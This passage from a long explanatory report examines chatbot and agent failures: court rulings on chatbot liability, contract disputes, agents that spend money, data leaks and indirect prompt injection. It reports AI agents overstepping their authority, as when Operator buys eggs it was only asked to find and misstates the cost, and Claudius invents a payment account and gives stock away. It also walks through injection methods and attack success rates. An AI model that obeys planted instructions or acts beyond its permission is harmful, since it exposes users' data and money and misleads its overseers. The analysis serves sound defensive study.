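Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, without a human decision behind its answers, and that the company's contractor had given it only accurate material from the company's own site. The court regarded the chatbot as a technical tool that the company had chosen to use and could control. As evidence of control, it cited two changes Aesthetify made after the complaint, an instruction to answer such questions neutrally and a filter that suppressed the German word for a medical specialist. The court also cited an earlier decision by Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which held a company responsible for software that assembled contracts from users' answers, even though no person took part in producing each document. Finally, Aesthetify argued that the public knows chatbots make mistakes. The court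 replied that many people trust a computer more than a person, and that the company would hardly have installed a chatbot if its customers distrusted the answers.

The court ordered Aesthetify to stop making the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for further breaches, and to pay €260 towards the cost of the original warning letter. It did not have to find that any patient had lost money. It allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that this ruling and *Moffatt* may begin a trend towards strict liability, under which a company is liable for its chatbot however careful it has been. That description fits the German ruling better than *Moffatt*, which formally depended on a lack of care.

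Developers of general-purpose chatbots may be in a different position. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) describes a December 2025 ruling by the Hangzhou Internet Court. A user named Liang had asked a chatbot about university admissions and received false information about a campus. When he objected, the chatbot repeated the error, promised him 100,000 yuan if the information proved wrong, and suggested that he take the matter to the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan.

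The court refused to enforce the promise for three reasons. An AI system is not a legal person in China and cannot bind itself. No evidence showed that the developer had used the chatbot to convey an intention to pay. Finally, Liang could not reasonably treat the output of a probabilistic system as the developer's commitment. His claim over the false information also failed, because the developer had displayed clear warnings and used the industry's normal measures to improve accuracy. The court stressed that Liang had suffered no actual harm. Neither side appealed.

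Much of the contrast comes from the setting. Aesthetify knew its doctors' qualifications and could have foreseen the question, whereas no developer can check a chatbot's answers about every campus in the country. But the Hangzhou court also expected users to know that AI output is unreliable, and the Hamm court did not. As models make fewer errors, people will have better reason to trust them, and a company will find it harder to argue that a customer should have doubted the answer, which could make it more likely to be held liable for the errors that remain.

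As of June 2026, DLA Piper knew of no similar American decision. But a 2025 California law, AB 316, prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They may still dispute causation, or argue that the harm was unforeseeable or partly someone else's fault.

### When does a promise become a contract?

These rulings mostly concern false information. In *Liability for AI* (2026), Marian Klingebiel of the law firm Unverzagt notes that a chatbot's wrong statements about prices or products could also create contractual obligations. Whether they do depends largely on the chatbot's authority, and *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, an article on customer service chatbots, distinguishes two kinds. Actual authority is what the business has permitted, which for a chatbot means its scripts and rules. Apparent authority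 is what the business has led a reasonable customer to believe. A hidden instruction never to grant discounts limits only actual authority. Customers cannot see the instruction, so they may still have a claim if the company presents the chatbot as its official service channel.

McDermott Will & Emery's *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts* (2024) reaches a similar result without treating the chatbot as a legal agent. It describes the chatbot as an instrument through which the company makes its own contracts, much like a vending machine. It borrows an illustration from the Restatement, an influential summary of American law, in which an owner trains a dog to fetch beer from a shop that bills the owner later. The owner still has to pay when the dog starts making trips that nobody ordered. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) instead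 compares chatbots to human agents, whose signatures can bind the company they work for.

Neither theory is much help to a customer who knows that the promise isn't serious. In December 2023, Chris Bakke tested the ChatGPT-based chatbot of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a car dealership. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, he told it to agree with anything the customer said and to end each reply by calling it a legally binding offer. He then offered $1 for a new Chevrolet Tahoe, and the chatbot accepted, calling the deal a legally binding offer. This was prompt injection in its simplest form, typed directly into the chat. The chatbot obeyed a customer's instructions without making up any facts about the car.

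No court ruled on the deal, and the dealership did not honour it. A Business Insider article, also in the AI Incident Database, described the deal as not legally binding. Bakke had dictated the acceptance himself, so he could hardly claim that the dealership had led him to believe in it. The Hamm court left open the related question of whether a company must answer for false statements that a user provokes with loaded questions. The Chevrolet episode mainly hurt Fullpath, the company that had supplied the chatbot. Futurism reports that Fullpath switched off the chatbot at Watsonville. Its chief executive maintained that most people who tried to make the chatbot go off script had failed. Fullpath had the logs, so he was in a position to know, but he also had a commercial interest in defending the product.

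A chatbot at a Canadian BMW dealership came much closer to making a binding promise in 2026. The chatbot, "Quinn", offered a customer named Giacomelli C$27,162.79 for his 2021 BMW X3. Jalopnik's *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer* reports that a salesperson then withdrew the offer because the dealership wanted to pay only C$20,000. Giacomelli still owed C$27,162.79 on the car, and a sales manager told CBC News that the chatbot had mistaken this debt for the price because of a human employee's miscommunication, according to The Drive. The dealership reinstated the offer after CBC News contacted it, at an extra cost of about C$7,000. A court never tested the promise, but Giacomelli would have had a far better argument than Bakke because the price was plausible and he had not manipulated the chatbot into offering it.

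Chatbots can also invent rules that leave customers worse off. In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI programming tool, found that it logged them out when they switched devices. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) describes how those who asked for help received an email from "Sam", which called the logouts expected behaviour under a new policy. eWeek quoted the supposed rule as "one device per subscription". Sam was an AI system, and the policy did not exist. A co-founder denied the rule on Reddit, apologised, and said the company was investigating a bug.

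The company disowned the rule at once, so nobody had to decide whether it bound customers. Some customers reportedly cancelled their subscriptions, so the company probably bore most of the cost. It could have reduced the damage by making clear that Sam was an AI. According to Klingebiel, the EU's AI Act requires businesses to tell people when they are communicating with an AI, starting on August 2, 2026.

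### Agents that spend money

An agent with access to a payment card can commit its user to a purchase without promising anything in words. The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025) describes one such purchase by OpenAI's Operator. The journalist, Geoffrey Fowler, had asked for the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. He logged in to grocery delivery services so that Operator could search them, which also gave it access to the credit cards he had saved there. Operator first found eggs for $5.99 at a site with a $20 minimum order, then moved to Instacart and bought a dozen for $13.19. A tip and fees raised the bill to $31.43, which Operator wrongly reported as $19.68. Fowler learned of the purchase from his credit-card app.

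Operator had misread its authority, because Fowler had asked it to find eggs, not buy them. Fowler bore the cost. Nobody litigated the purchase, but the example of the beer-fetching dog suggests that the seller was entitled to its money, since it had received an ordinary order from a customer's own account. Whether OpenAI owed Fowler anything is a separate question. The company's rules required Operator to ask before any purchase, and OpenAI admitted that it had fallen short of them.

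OpenAI also said that it was investigating why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations", and promised to get better at detecting ambiguous situations in which the model should ask. This suggests that the safeguard depended at least partly on the model detecting that it needed permission. If so, the error that led Operator to buy the eggs could also have led it to skip the confirmation. A confirmation required by the payment system would have worked even when the model misunderstood its task. OpenAI's later agent in ChatGPT is also meant to ask before making a purchase, according to AARP.

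In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI, tested an agent with wider commercial powers. They had Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. It invented a payment account and for a time told customers to send their money there. It priced metal cubes below cost because it had not looked up what they were worth. Customers also persuaded it to give them discount codes and free goods, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube.

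The shop could not easily have disowned these giveaways. Anthropic had given Claudius the power to set prices, customers received the goods, and the shop took the loss. When an employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense because 99% of the customers were staff, Claudius announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Anthropic suspected that the model's training as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests.

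For the second phase of the experiment, described in *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic switched its agent, Claudius, to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It also improved the agent's instructions and gave it better tools, including an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. Weeks with losses largely disappeared. Anthropic thought one of the most effective changes was a fixed procedure that made Claudius research prices and delivery times before quoting them. The experiment can't show how much the better models contributed, because so much changed at once and customers had also begun to tire of asking for deals.

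Anthropic also added a second agent, "Seymour Cash", as a chief executive to control spending. Discounts then fell by about 80%, and the shop gave away half as many items. But Seymour approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, so the shop was still being generous, partly in other ways. Both agents ran on the same model, and Anthropic found that the supervisor shared many of the shopkeeper's weaknesses. An approval step adds less protection when the same request can persuade both the agent and its supervisor.

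The agents corrected some errors as soon as a person supplied a missing fact. The two agents were ready to fix a price in advance for 400 pounds of onions until an employee told them about a 1958 American law against such contracts. Claudius also tried to hire an employee as a security guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage, but backed down when someone pointed out that it had no authority to hire. In both cases, the correction came from a colleague who happened to see the conversation. A business that left its agent unsupervised could not count on that.

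### What better information would fix

In most of these failures, a specific piece of information might have prevented the mistake, and a specific limit might have contained it.

| Case | What went wrong | Information that might have helped | Limit the deployer could have set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada | Wrong rule, perhaps in text a person wrote | The current refund policy | Refund answers copied only from the policy page |
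| Aesthetify | Invented fact | The doctors' real qualifications | No answers about qualifications |
| Cursor | Invented fact | The real policies and the suspected bug | Human review of messages about policy |
| BMW dealership | Debt mistaken for a price | A clear label on the figure | A manager's approval for each offer |
| Chevrolet | Yielded to a customer | Probably none | No power to agree to a sale |
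| Operator | Misread its authority | A more explicit request | No access to saved cards |
| Anthropic's shop | Invented facts and yielded to customers | The cost of each item | A minimum price in the checkout system |

Better information should help most with invented facts, but even there accurate documents are not enough. Aesthetify's material was accurate, by the company's account, but did not cover the question. The model also has to recognise when it lacks an answer, and testers can measure how often current models guess instead. Better information helps less when an agent gives in to customers. Claudius could have known the exact cost of a tungsten cube and still given one away, because the deployer had let it set the price.

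Technical limits work better for transactions than for statements. A company can withhold a payment card from an agent or program the checkout to refuse a price below cost, and the limit will hold whatever the model does. But any chatbot that can answer questions can make a false statement, and the company can rule that out only by restricting what the chatbot may discuss, which also makes it less useful.

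More capable agents may also change which promises count as authorised. If businesses come to trust agents with negotiations and purchases, customers will have better reason to believe that an agent is allowed to make a deal. Apparent authority depends on such beliefs, so a larger share of the mistaken promises that agents still make could be binding.

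## How do AI assistants leak private data when nobody is attacking them?

An assistant can do harm by giving a correct answer to the wrong person. In some leaks an attacker planted instructions for the assistant, but others had no attacker. In those cases, an assistant had access to files that should have been closed to it, a product published conversations that its users thought were private, or an agent wrote software that left a database open. Most of these are failures of access control, the rules for who may read what. Such failures are much older than language models, but in some cases the model's own mistakes also contributed.

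### Assistants that can read too much

Programmers keep code on the website GitHub in repositories, which their owners can make public or private. In August 2024, the security company Lasso saw a claim on LinkedIn that OpenAI was exposing private repositories. Lasso's *Wayback Copilot* (2025) describes its investigation. The repository in the claim had once been public, and Microsoft's search engine, Bing, still listed it. ChatGPT got the name from Bing but made up the contents. Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, returned real content from one of Lasso's own repositories, which the company had made public by mistake and then made private again. Bing had kept a copy in its cache, a store of saved web pages, and Copilot was apparently reading that.

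Lasso then listed repositories that organisations had made public at some point in 2024, checked which ones were no longer public, and searched Bing's cache for copies. It extracted 20,580 repositories and counted 16,290 affected organisations. The copies contained more than 300 access keys and other secrets. TechCrunch's *Thousands of exposed GitHub repositories, now private, can still be accessed* (2025) reported that all of these repositories still had data accessible through Copilot, but Lasso's method doesn't establish that. The company counted copies in Bing's cache and describes only a few retrievals through Copilot itself. Its count also includes repositories that owners had deleted rather than made private, because GitHub shows the same error in both cases. Amazon denied that the problem affected it. Lasso removed its references to Amazon's cloud business on legal advice but stood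 by the research.

Microsoft rated the problem as low severity and called the caching acceptable, but it withdrew public access to the cached pages in December 2024 or January 2025 (accounts differ). Copilot could still read them. On January 14, 2025, Lasso used it to retrieve code from a deleted repository that had held a tool for bypassing the safeguards on Microsoft's own AI products. Before the fix, anyone could open Bing's copies, so Copilot only made an existing exposure easier to find. Afterwards, it could reveal content from pages that people could no longer open themselves. The model made no mistake at either stage, since it answered questions from material that Microsoft had let it search.

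Kumar and colleagues class this case as realised harm because real private code and working secrets came out of the cache. That label is debatable. Lasso (2025) said in a press release that some of the credentials gave access to company systems, but did not report that anyone else had used them.

A second Copilot case, involving the office version, Microsoft 365 Copilot, came to light in early 2026. Organisations can label emails confidential and set rules that keep automated tools away from them, but Copilot summarised such emails in the Sent and Drafts folders anyway. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* quotes Microsoft's advisory acknowledging the fault and gives January 21 as the date the company identified it. Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails Despite DLP Safeguards* attributes the bug to a code error,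 so a more capable model would presumably have summarised the same emails.

Whether this was a leak depends on who read the summaries. According to Intelligibberish's *Microsoft Copilot Was Reading 'Confidential' Emails for a Month* (2026), a much less established source than the trade press, Microsoft said that nobody saw anything they were not already authorised to see. If so, the harm was narrower than the headlines suggested: the labels that organisations had used to keep certain text out of an AI system did not work for some weeks.

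### Products that publish private conversations

In 2025, Meta's stand-alone AI app had a public "Discover" feed meant to show people how others used the chatbot. 404 Media's *Meta Invents New Way to Humiliate Users* found harmless pictures there, but also whole conversations full of embarrassing and sensitive personal details. Android Authority's *Meta AI’s public feed is a gold mine of accidental oversharing* (2025) lists confessions, medical information and legal dilemmas among the posts.

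According to DIGIT, Meta said that chats stayed private unless a user chose to share them. That seems accurate, but some users apparently thought the Share button saved a chat for their own use. The evidence is mostly that few people would knowingly publish what these chats contained, so nobody knows how many users misunderstood the button. In a petition page, *Meta* (2025), the Mozilla Foundation asked the company to use the phone's ordinary sharing menu, which people already associate with posting in public. It also asked Meta to notify everyone who had shared a chat and explain how to delete it.

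A confusing button caused the leak, not a decision by the chatbot, and the same button in a diary app could have caused the same leak. The AI still mattered because people confide in a chatbot that gives sympathetic, useful answers. They will probably confide more as chatbots improve, which makes a confusing button more harmful.

Lovable, a company whose agent builds web applications from plain-language descriptions, faced a similar dispute over the word "public" in April 2026. It had made projects and users' chats with the agent private by default the previous December. In February, according to a company statement quoted in The Stack's *Lovable spews user data*, it "accidentally re-enabled access to chats on public projects" while reorganising permissions. A researcher reported an access flaw on March 3 and made it public 48 days later, when it still affected older projects. The Next Web's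 *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days* reports that anyone with a free account could read those projects' source code, which sometimes contained a database password. Through a project belonging to the Danish nonprofit Connected Women in AI, the researcher accessed real people's names, job titles and payment identifiers.

Lovable first denied a breach and said the visibility was intentional. It later apologised and explained what "public" had meant at different times, in a statement reproduced in CommunityOne's *Lovable Clarifies Public Project Chat Visibility*. According to the company, a mistake in its own permissions system made the chats visible, and the agent was not involved.

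### Agents that write leaky software

The software that Lovable's agent produces has also had problems. A typical application keeps its users' records in an online database, where rules called row-level security determine which records each visitor may read. An application without these rules can look finished, because its owner logs in and sees the right page. But a visitor who queries the database directly may be able to read everyone else's records.

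*Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025) reports that 170 of 1,645 projects scanned from Lovable's public showcase, about 10%, had missing or inadequate access rules. The exposed data included names, phone numbers, payment details and access keys. Figures about AI failures rarely include the number of cases checked, as this one does. The 10% rate is probably too low for the showcase, since the scan covered only homepages, and it may not apply to Lovable's other applications. Palmer worked for Replit, a competitor, but an engineer at Palantir independently found the same weakness and showed publicly in April 2025 that he could extract people's debts and home addresses.

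Palmer told Lovable about the problem in March. The company responded in late April with a security scanner, which by his account checked whether rules existed but not whether they were correct. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), an entry in a Spanish government catalogue of software vulnerabilities, rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity. It also records Lovable's objection that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their application's data. This is a weak defence for a product aimed at people who cannot program. Palmer suspected that many users did not understand the settings or realize they were exposing anything.

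In February 2026, the entrepreneur Taimur Khan examined an educational application built with Lovable and found that its login check was reversed. Wang and colleagues attribute this flaw to more than 170 Lovable applications, but it is a separate finding about this one. TechRadar's *Vibe coding service Lovable accused of hosting malware-ridden apps* quotes Khan's summary of the code's logic as "if you're a logged-in user, deny access". Strangers could view all user data, delete accounts and submit grades. The Next Web puts the exposure at 18,697 user records, including 4,538 student accounts. Khan reported the problem to Lovable's support service, which closed his ticket without a reply.

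Owners can also expose data through an application whose code works as designed. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that the security firm Red Access found 380,000 publicly accessible items made with Lovable, Replit, Base44 and Netlify. About 5,000 contained sensitive corporate data. Axios confirmed several exposures itself, including a Brazilian bank's internal financial information and a British cabinet supplier's unredacted customer-service conversations. Some of the tools made applications public unless the user changed a setting.

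The vendors disputed the findings. Replit said that public applications are expected to be accessible, and Base44 said that the owners of two of the applications had deliberately made them public. Lovable and Base44 complained that Red Access had not given them the addresses they needed to investigate. Axios confirmed through its own checks that real companies had exposed real data, but the figure of 5,000 comes only from Red Access.

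### Wrong advice inside Meta

In March 2026, a Meta engineer used an internal AI agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on a company forum. The agent was supposed to show its answer only to the engineer, but it posted the answer on the forum without asking. According to an article from The Verge in the AI Incident Database, an employee followed the agent's incorrect advice, which temporarily gave Meta employees access to sensitive data they were not authorised to see. Meta classed the incident as SEV1, its second-highest severity level. The Information, which broke the story and had seen an internal incident report, described the exposed data as belonging to both the company and its users. Meta confirmed the incident but said that "no user data was mishandled".

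The agent posted its advice without permission, but the data was exposed because the advice was wrong and an employee acted on it. Press reports that called the agent "rogue" were therefore misleading about the cause. An approval step would have helped only if the engineer had noticed the error before approving the answer. Meta's systems also allowed one person's mistake to expose sensitive data to colleagues, regardless of how the advice reached that person.

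### Which leaks needed the model to fail?

The public record says more about who could have seen the data than about who did.

| Case | Who could see the data | How long | Misuse reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot and GitHub | Anyone who asked Copilot the right question | At least November 2024 to mid-January 2025 | None beyond Lasso's own retrievals |
| Copilot and confidential email | Only people already entitled to it, by Microsoft's reported account | Roughly four weeks from January 21, 2026 | None |
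| Meta's Discover feed | Anyone | At least June 12 to July 3, 2025 | None beyond strangers reading the chats |
| Lovable's database rules | Anyone who queried the databases | At least two months on one site | An engineer extracted personal data as a public demonstration |
| Reversed login check | Anyone | Unknown | None |
| Lovable's older projects | Anyone with a free account | At least 48 days | None beyond the researcher's test |
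| Meta's internal agent | Meta employees without permission | About two hours, according to OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026) | None, according to Meta |

The lack of reported misuse is only weakly reassuring. Someone who copies records from an open database may leave no trace that a small application's owner would notice, and a stolen key can remain useful long after the leak.

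Even if the models had made no mistakes, both Copilot cases, Meta's feed and the chats that Lovable reopened would still have exposed private data, because the faults were in a cache, a filter, a button and a permissions system. Khan's reversed login check would not have existed, assuming the agent wrote it, and the Meta employee would have received correct advice. A better agent would also have written the rules missing from the 170 applications, but Lovable could have greatly reduced the damage with the same agent by refusing to publish any application without them.

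Better models should therefore leak less through the code they write, but they may leak more through search. Many badly protected files have stayed private in practice because nobody knew where to look, and an assistant that searches well removes that protection. A capable model might notice that a document looks confidential and withhold it, but it usually cannot tell from the text whether the person asking is entitled to read it. The software around the model has to check that person's current permissions on every request. Copilot, for example, answered questions about closed repositories from a copy made when they were still open.

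## Why do agents obey instructions hidden in what they read?

Attackers can also cause leaks deliberately through indirect prompt injection, which means writing instructions into an email, a web page or a file and waiting for somebody's agent to read it. The man who got a car dealership's chatbot to agree to a $1 Chevrolet typed his instructions straight into the chat, but an indirect attacker never interacts with the agent directly, and the user who suffers has done nothing unusual. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) gave the first systematic account of these attacks. Google DeepMind researchers Kurakin, Karande and colleagues still use its definition in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), and rank such attacks among the top security risks for agents.

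### One stream of text

Anthropic gives a simple example in its September 2026 system card (a developer's report on how it tested a model) for Claude Fable 5.1. An attacker sends a user an email with hidden text that tells the user's agent to forward the last month of internal messages to an outside address. Later, the user asks the agent to summarise the inbox. The scaffolding joins the developer's system prompt, the user's request and the contents of the emails into one sequence of text, which the model continues. If the hidden text influences the model enough, the continuation includes a command to forward the messages. The mail system runs the command because it comes from the user's account. It checks whether the user may forward mail, but not who wrote the text that led to the command.

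Developers use special markers to show the model where the system prompt, the user's message and a tool's result begin. They also train it to give the developer and the user priority over everything else, a ranking called the instruction hierarchy. But the markers are just more input, and the model follows the ranking because of its training, not because the software enforces it. A well-written database program, by contrast, sends commands and customers' data separately, so text that a customer enters as a surname can't run as a command.

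Attackers can exploit this by imitating the markers. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues ran a public competition in which people tried to hijack agents, then replayed some of the successful attacks on other models (*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, 2026). Attacks that used fake formatting, or fake messages from the user and the assistant, were among the three most successful kinds, each succeeding about 30% of the time.

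Users often want agents to follow instructions in outside content, so a model can't ignore them all. An installation guide is a list of commands, and a colleague's email may ask for a file that the user would gladly send. The agent has to judge whether a step serves the user's request. Kurakin and colleagues found that their most effective attacking model was better than weaker ones at making an unwanted action look like a required step in the user's task.

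### What an attacker needs

A leak requires access to private data, exposure to text that an outsider can write, and a way to send something out. The security company Palo Alto Networks warned about nearly the same combination in the AI assistant Moltbot, according to *AI Agents Gone Rogue*, a list of agent failures kept by Oso, which sells access controls.

Other entries on the list show how easily each condition arises. An agent connected to the database service Supabase used a key that could open every table, so one successful injection exposed all of them. GitHub lets strangers post on public projects, and an agent that reads their posts may also have access to its owner's private code. In Notion, a tool for notes and documents, the agent's web search requests could carry private text to an outside site. Researchers also got Anthropic's agent Claude Cowork to upload a user's files to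 an attacker's Anthropic account.

Removing any one of the three conditions prevents the leak. In the office manager example, the payroll file would stay in the firm if the agent could not open it, if it read only internal mail, or if it could not write to new addresses. Sabotage, however, doesn't require a way to send data out. Kurakin and colleagues describe a document with hidden instructions that make an email assistant delete the user's messages. This attack requires only that the agent read outside text and have a tool that can delete messages.

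### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, which researchers disclosed in June 2025, met all three conditions in a widely used product, Microsoft 365 Copilot. The attacker sent a crafted email to someone at the target organisation. When that person later asked Copilot a question, Copilot searched for relevant material and retrieved the email along with data the attacker wanted. The model followed the instructions planted in the email, and private data left the organisation without the user clicking anything.

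Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, identifies the flaw as CVE-2025-32711 and describes the attack as needing no user interaction. Kumar and colleagues are more precise, explaining that Copilot retrieved the email during a conversation the user had started, so the victim had to use Copilot, though only in the ordinary way. The usual advice about not clicking suspicious links is therefore useless against this attack.

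Kumar and colleagues seem right to class the case as a demonstrated weakness with no known victim, although the paper they cite for it has "real-world exploit" in its title. The researchers proved that the whole attack route was open in a commercial product, which is stronger evidence than a test on an imitation. They did not show that any criminal had found the route or thought it worth using.

### Why are confirmed victims hard to find?

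Most public examples of injection do not identify a victim. Oso lists eight cases under "tricked agents" but names no organisation that lost anything in any of them. Some entries are worded as if a loss had occurred, such as one on the business software ServiceNow that reads "Sensitive corporate data leaked or modified". The Agent Incident Registry contains 92 real-world attacks that harmed someone, but that count covers all methods of attack, not only injection.

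A cryptocurrency agent's transfer of 55.5 ETH to a thief in March 2025 is often cited, but it is a doubtful example of indirect injection. The developer reportedly said that the thief had broken into the agent's control dashboard and queued the instructions there. If so, the instructions came through a channel that the agent was supposed to obey, and a model that ignored all outside content would still have sent the money.

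People also hide instructions for language models outside laboratories. Kurakin and colleagues mention researchers who hid requests for favourable reviews in their papers, in case a reviewer gave the paper to a language model. It is hard to say who was harmed in such a case, or how, and a reviewer who never noticed the hidden text could not report it.

Victims of more harmful attacks may not notice either. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, nearly every attack also had to leave no sign in the agent's final answer to count as successful. In one scenario, the agent marks an email about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary. The user sees a normal summary and misses the deadline. The agent's log would reveal the attack, but few people read logs that long. The shortage of confirmed victims is therefore weak evidence that such attacks are rare.

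Another, more reassuring explanation is that the contestants could see the agent's whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. A criminal would usually have to guess both, and may still find it easier to steal a password.

### How well do current models resist?

The competition gives a baseline for 2025 models. Its 464 participants attempted about 272,000 attacks against 13 models, and 8,648 of those attacks succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even against Opus 4.5, participants found a working attack in 13 of 37 scenarios. Successes accumulated at a roughly steady pace throughout, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

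Newer models do much better against the attacks people devised there. Fewer than 1% of them now succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models, according to Kurakin and colleagues. Cross writes that OpenAI reported a score of 97.13% for GPT-6 Sol on resistance to indirect injection, which implies that about one attack in 35 worked. The same model scored 99.99% against instructions typed by a user.

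Single attempts matter less than they seem to, because sending another email costs almost nothing. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability *p*, an attacker with *k* attempts would succeed at least once with probability

P = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Several tests report what happens over repeated attempts. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of success, an attacker would have a 14% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts and an 87% chance in 200. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) gave an automated attacker up to 64 attempts at each of 1,024 browser tasks. The attacker started with a fixed attack and revised it after each failure. VentureBeat took its figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. The Claude figures from Anthropic's own cards were measured without its safeguards against injection, and the Gemini figure was measured without Google's.

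| Test | Model | First attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks saved from competitions (Anthropic) | Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% after 15 |
| The same attacks | Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4.8% after 15 |
| Controlling a computer screen (VentureBeat) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 |
| Browser tasks (*BrowseSafe++*) | Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% after up to 64 |
| The same tasks | GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% after up to 64 |
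| Unrelated tool calls (Kurakin and colleagues) | Gemini 4 Argon | Not given | 13% after 150, 34% after 320 |

The rows are not comparable because the tasks and attackers differ. Even for one model, results depend heavily on the setting. When Opus 4.6 controlled a screen, an attacker with 200 attempts had a nearly four-in-five chance of at least one success, but in a restricted coding environment all 200 attempts failed. An average over many models is even less informative about any one of them. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark, found that 19.6% of attack runs succeeded across a set of models that included both GPT-5.4 and the older Claude 3 Haiku.

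The result also depends on how recent the attacks are. In July 2026, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported a 2.0% failure rate for Opus 5 after 15 attempts on the saved competition attacks. By September, the reported rate was 4.8%. Anthropic had meanwhile added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its reported results and changed some test conditions, so the test probably became harder while the model stayed the same.

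### Attackers who adapt

Testing a defence against a fixed set of attacks measures its resistance to methods attackers have already tried. Real attackers can study a defence before choosing a method, and good testers can do the same. Kurakin and colleagues describe how Nasr and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite attacks in response to each failure. The rewritten attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve published defences tested, for which the originally reported attack success rates were close to zero.

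*BrowseSafe++* shows how misleading it can be to test models only against fixed attacks. GPT-5.5 had the lowest failure rate of the seven models against the original attacks, but it failed more than twice as often as Sonnet 5 once the attacker could revise them. The attacker eventually defeated all seven models in 284 of the 1,024 tasks.

Anthropic's September card contains a similar reversal. Fable 5.1 did better than Opus 5 on the saved competition attacks but worse against Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan that had practised on the test's 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models. Given 200 attempts at each scenario, Shade broke 31 of the 40 with Fable 5.1, 27 with Opus 5 and 7 with Sonnet 5, a less expensive model. Per attempt, it succeeded 9.3% of the time against Fable 5.1, 2.7% against Opus 5 and 0.3% against Sonnet 5.

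These figures also show the limits of the formula above. If every attempt against Fable 5.1 had the same 9.3% chance of success, 200 attempts would almost certainly break every scenario, but nine scenarios withstood the attacks. The weakness is concentrated in particular tasks, so a company that uses an agent for one kind of work could face a much higher or lower risk than the average.

Kurakin and colleagues built a stronger attacker, a swarm of 16 AI agents in eight teams. The agents tested injections, shared notes, and could see the other teams' best attempts. In each of the 100 scenarios, they had to get the target to make a tool call that was unrelated to the user's task and often harmless. In one, they had to trick an agent booking a tutoring session into recording someone's blood pressure.

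The public record of EchoLeak doesn't show whether a hijacked model mistakes a planted command for the user's or recognises that it was planted and complies anyway. The harmless goals address this question. A model can refuse to send passwords to a stranger because the request looks malicious, without noticing that the user never made it. A harmless goal removes that clue, so the model has to rely on the source of the instruction. Models that score well on malicious requests may therefore be worse at telling sources apart than their scores suggest. The swarm's successes don't prove this on their own, because Kurakin and colleagues changed both the goals and the attacker from earlier tests.

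Without Google's outer defences, Gemini 4 Argon resisted in 66% of scenarios when the attacking swarm ran on Argon and used its full budget. The next best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, resisted in 10%. Three leading open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, resisted in 1% each. Within 150 attempts, Argon resisted every attack when the swarm ran on any of three weaker Gemini models, but only 87% when it ran on Argon.

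All of these tests favour the attacker in some respects. Anthropic points out that real attackers don't usually know the details of a deployment and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. But if a product is sold to the public, an attacker can buy a subscription and practise on their own account before sending anything to a target. Attacks that worked on Claude Opus 4.5 in the competition also succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models.

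### Can training solve the problem?

Anthropic's recent results make the best case for training as a defense. The Anthropic system card for Opus 5 reports that attackers succeeded 3.7% of the time in browser tests without safeguards, down from 31.5% for the previous Opus model. Both models could reason before acting. With Anthropic's safeguards in place, attackers failed in all 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny, who called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" and found this more exciting than any of the model's other scores.

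The competition also suggests that a model's resistance to attack depends more on its developer's training methods than on its general ability. Dziemian and colleagues compared attackers' success rates with models' scores on a difficult science test and found a weak correlation (−0.31, which could easily be chance in a sample of 13). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored about the same on the test, yet attackers succeeded nearly twice as often against Gemini. If resistance depends on training, developers can improve it. According to Kurakin and colleagues, for example, Wallace and colleagues (2026) trained an attacking model and a defending model against each other.

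But progress has not been steady. Claude Mythos 5 let through 29.7% of the browser attacks, while Sonnet 5 let through 0.9%. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* criticised Anthropic for reporting under a reassuring headline that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become worse at blocking injection. The Decoder notes that OpenAI has admitted prompt injection may never be fully solved. Kurakin and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely only on hardening the model.

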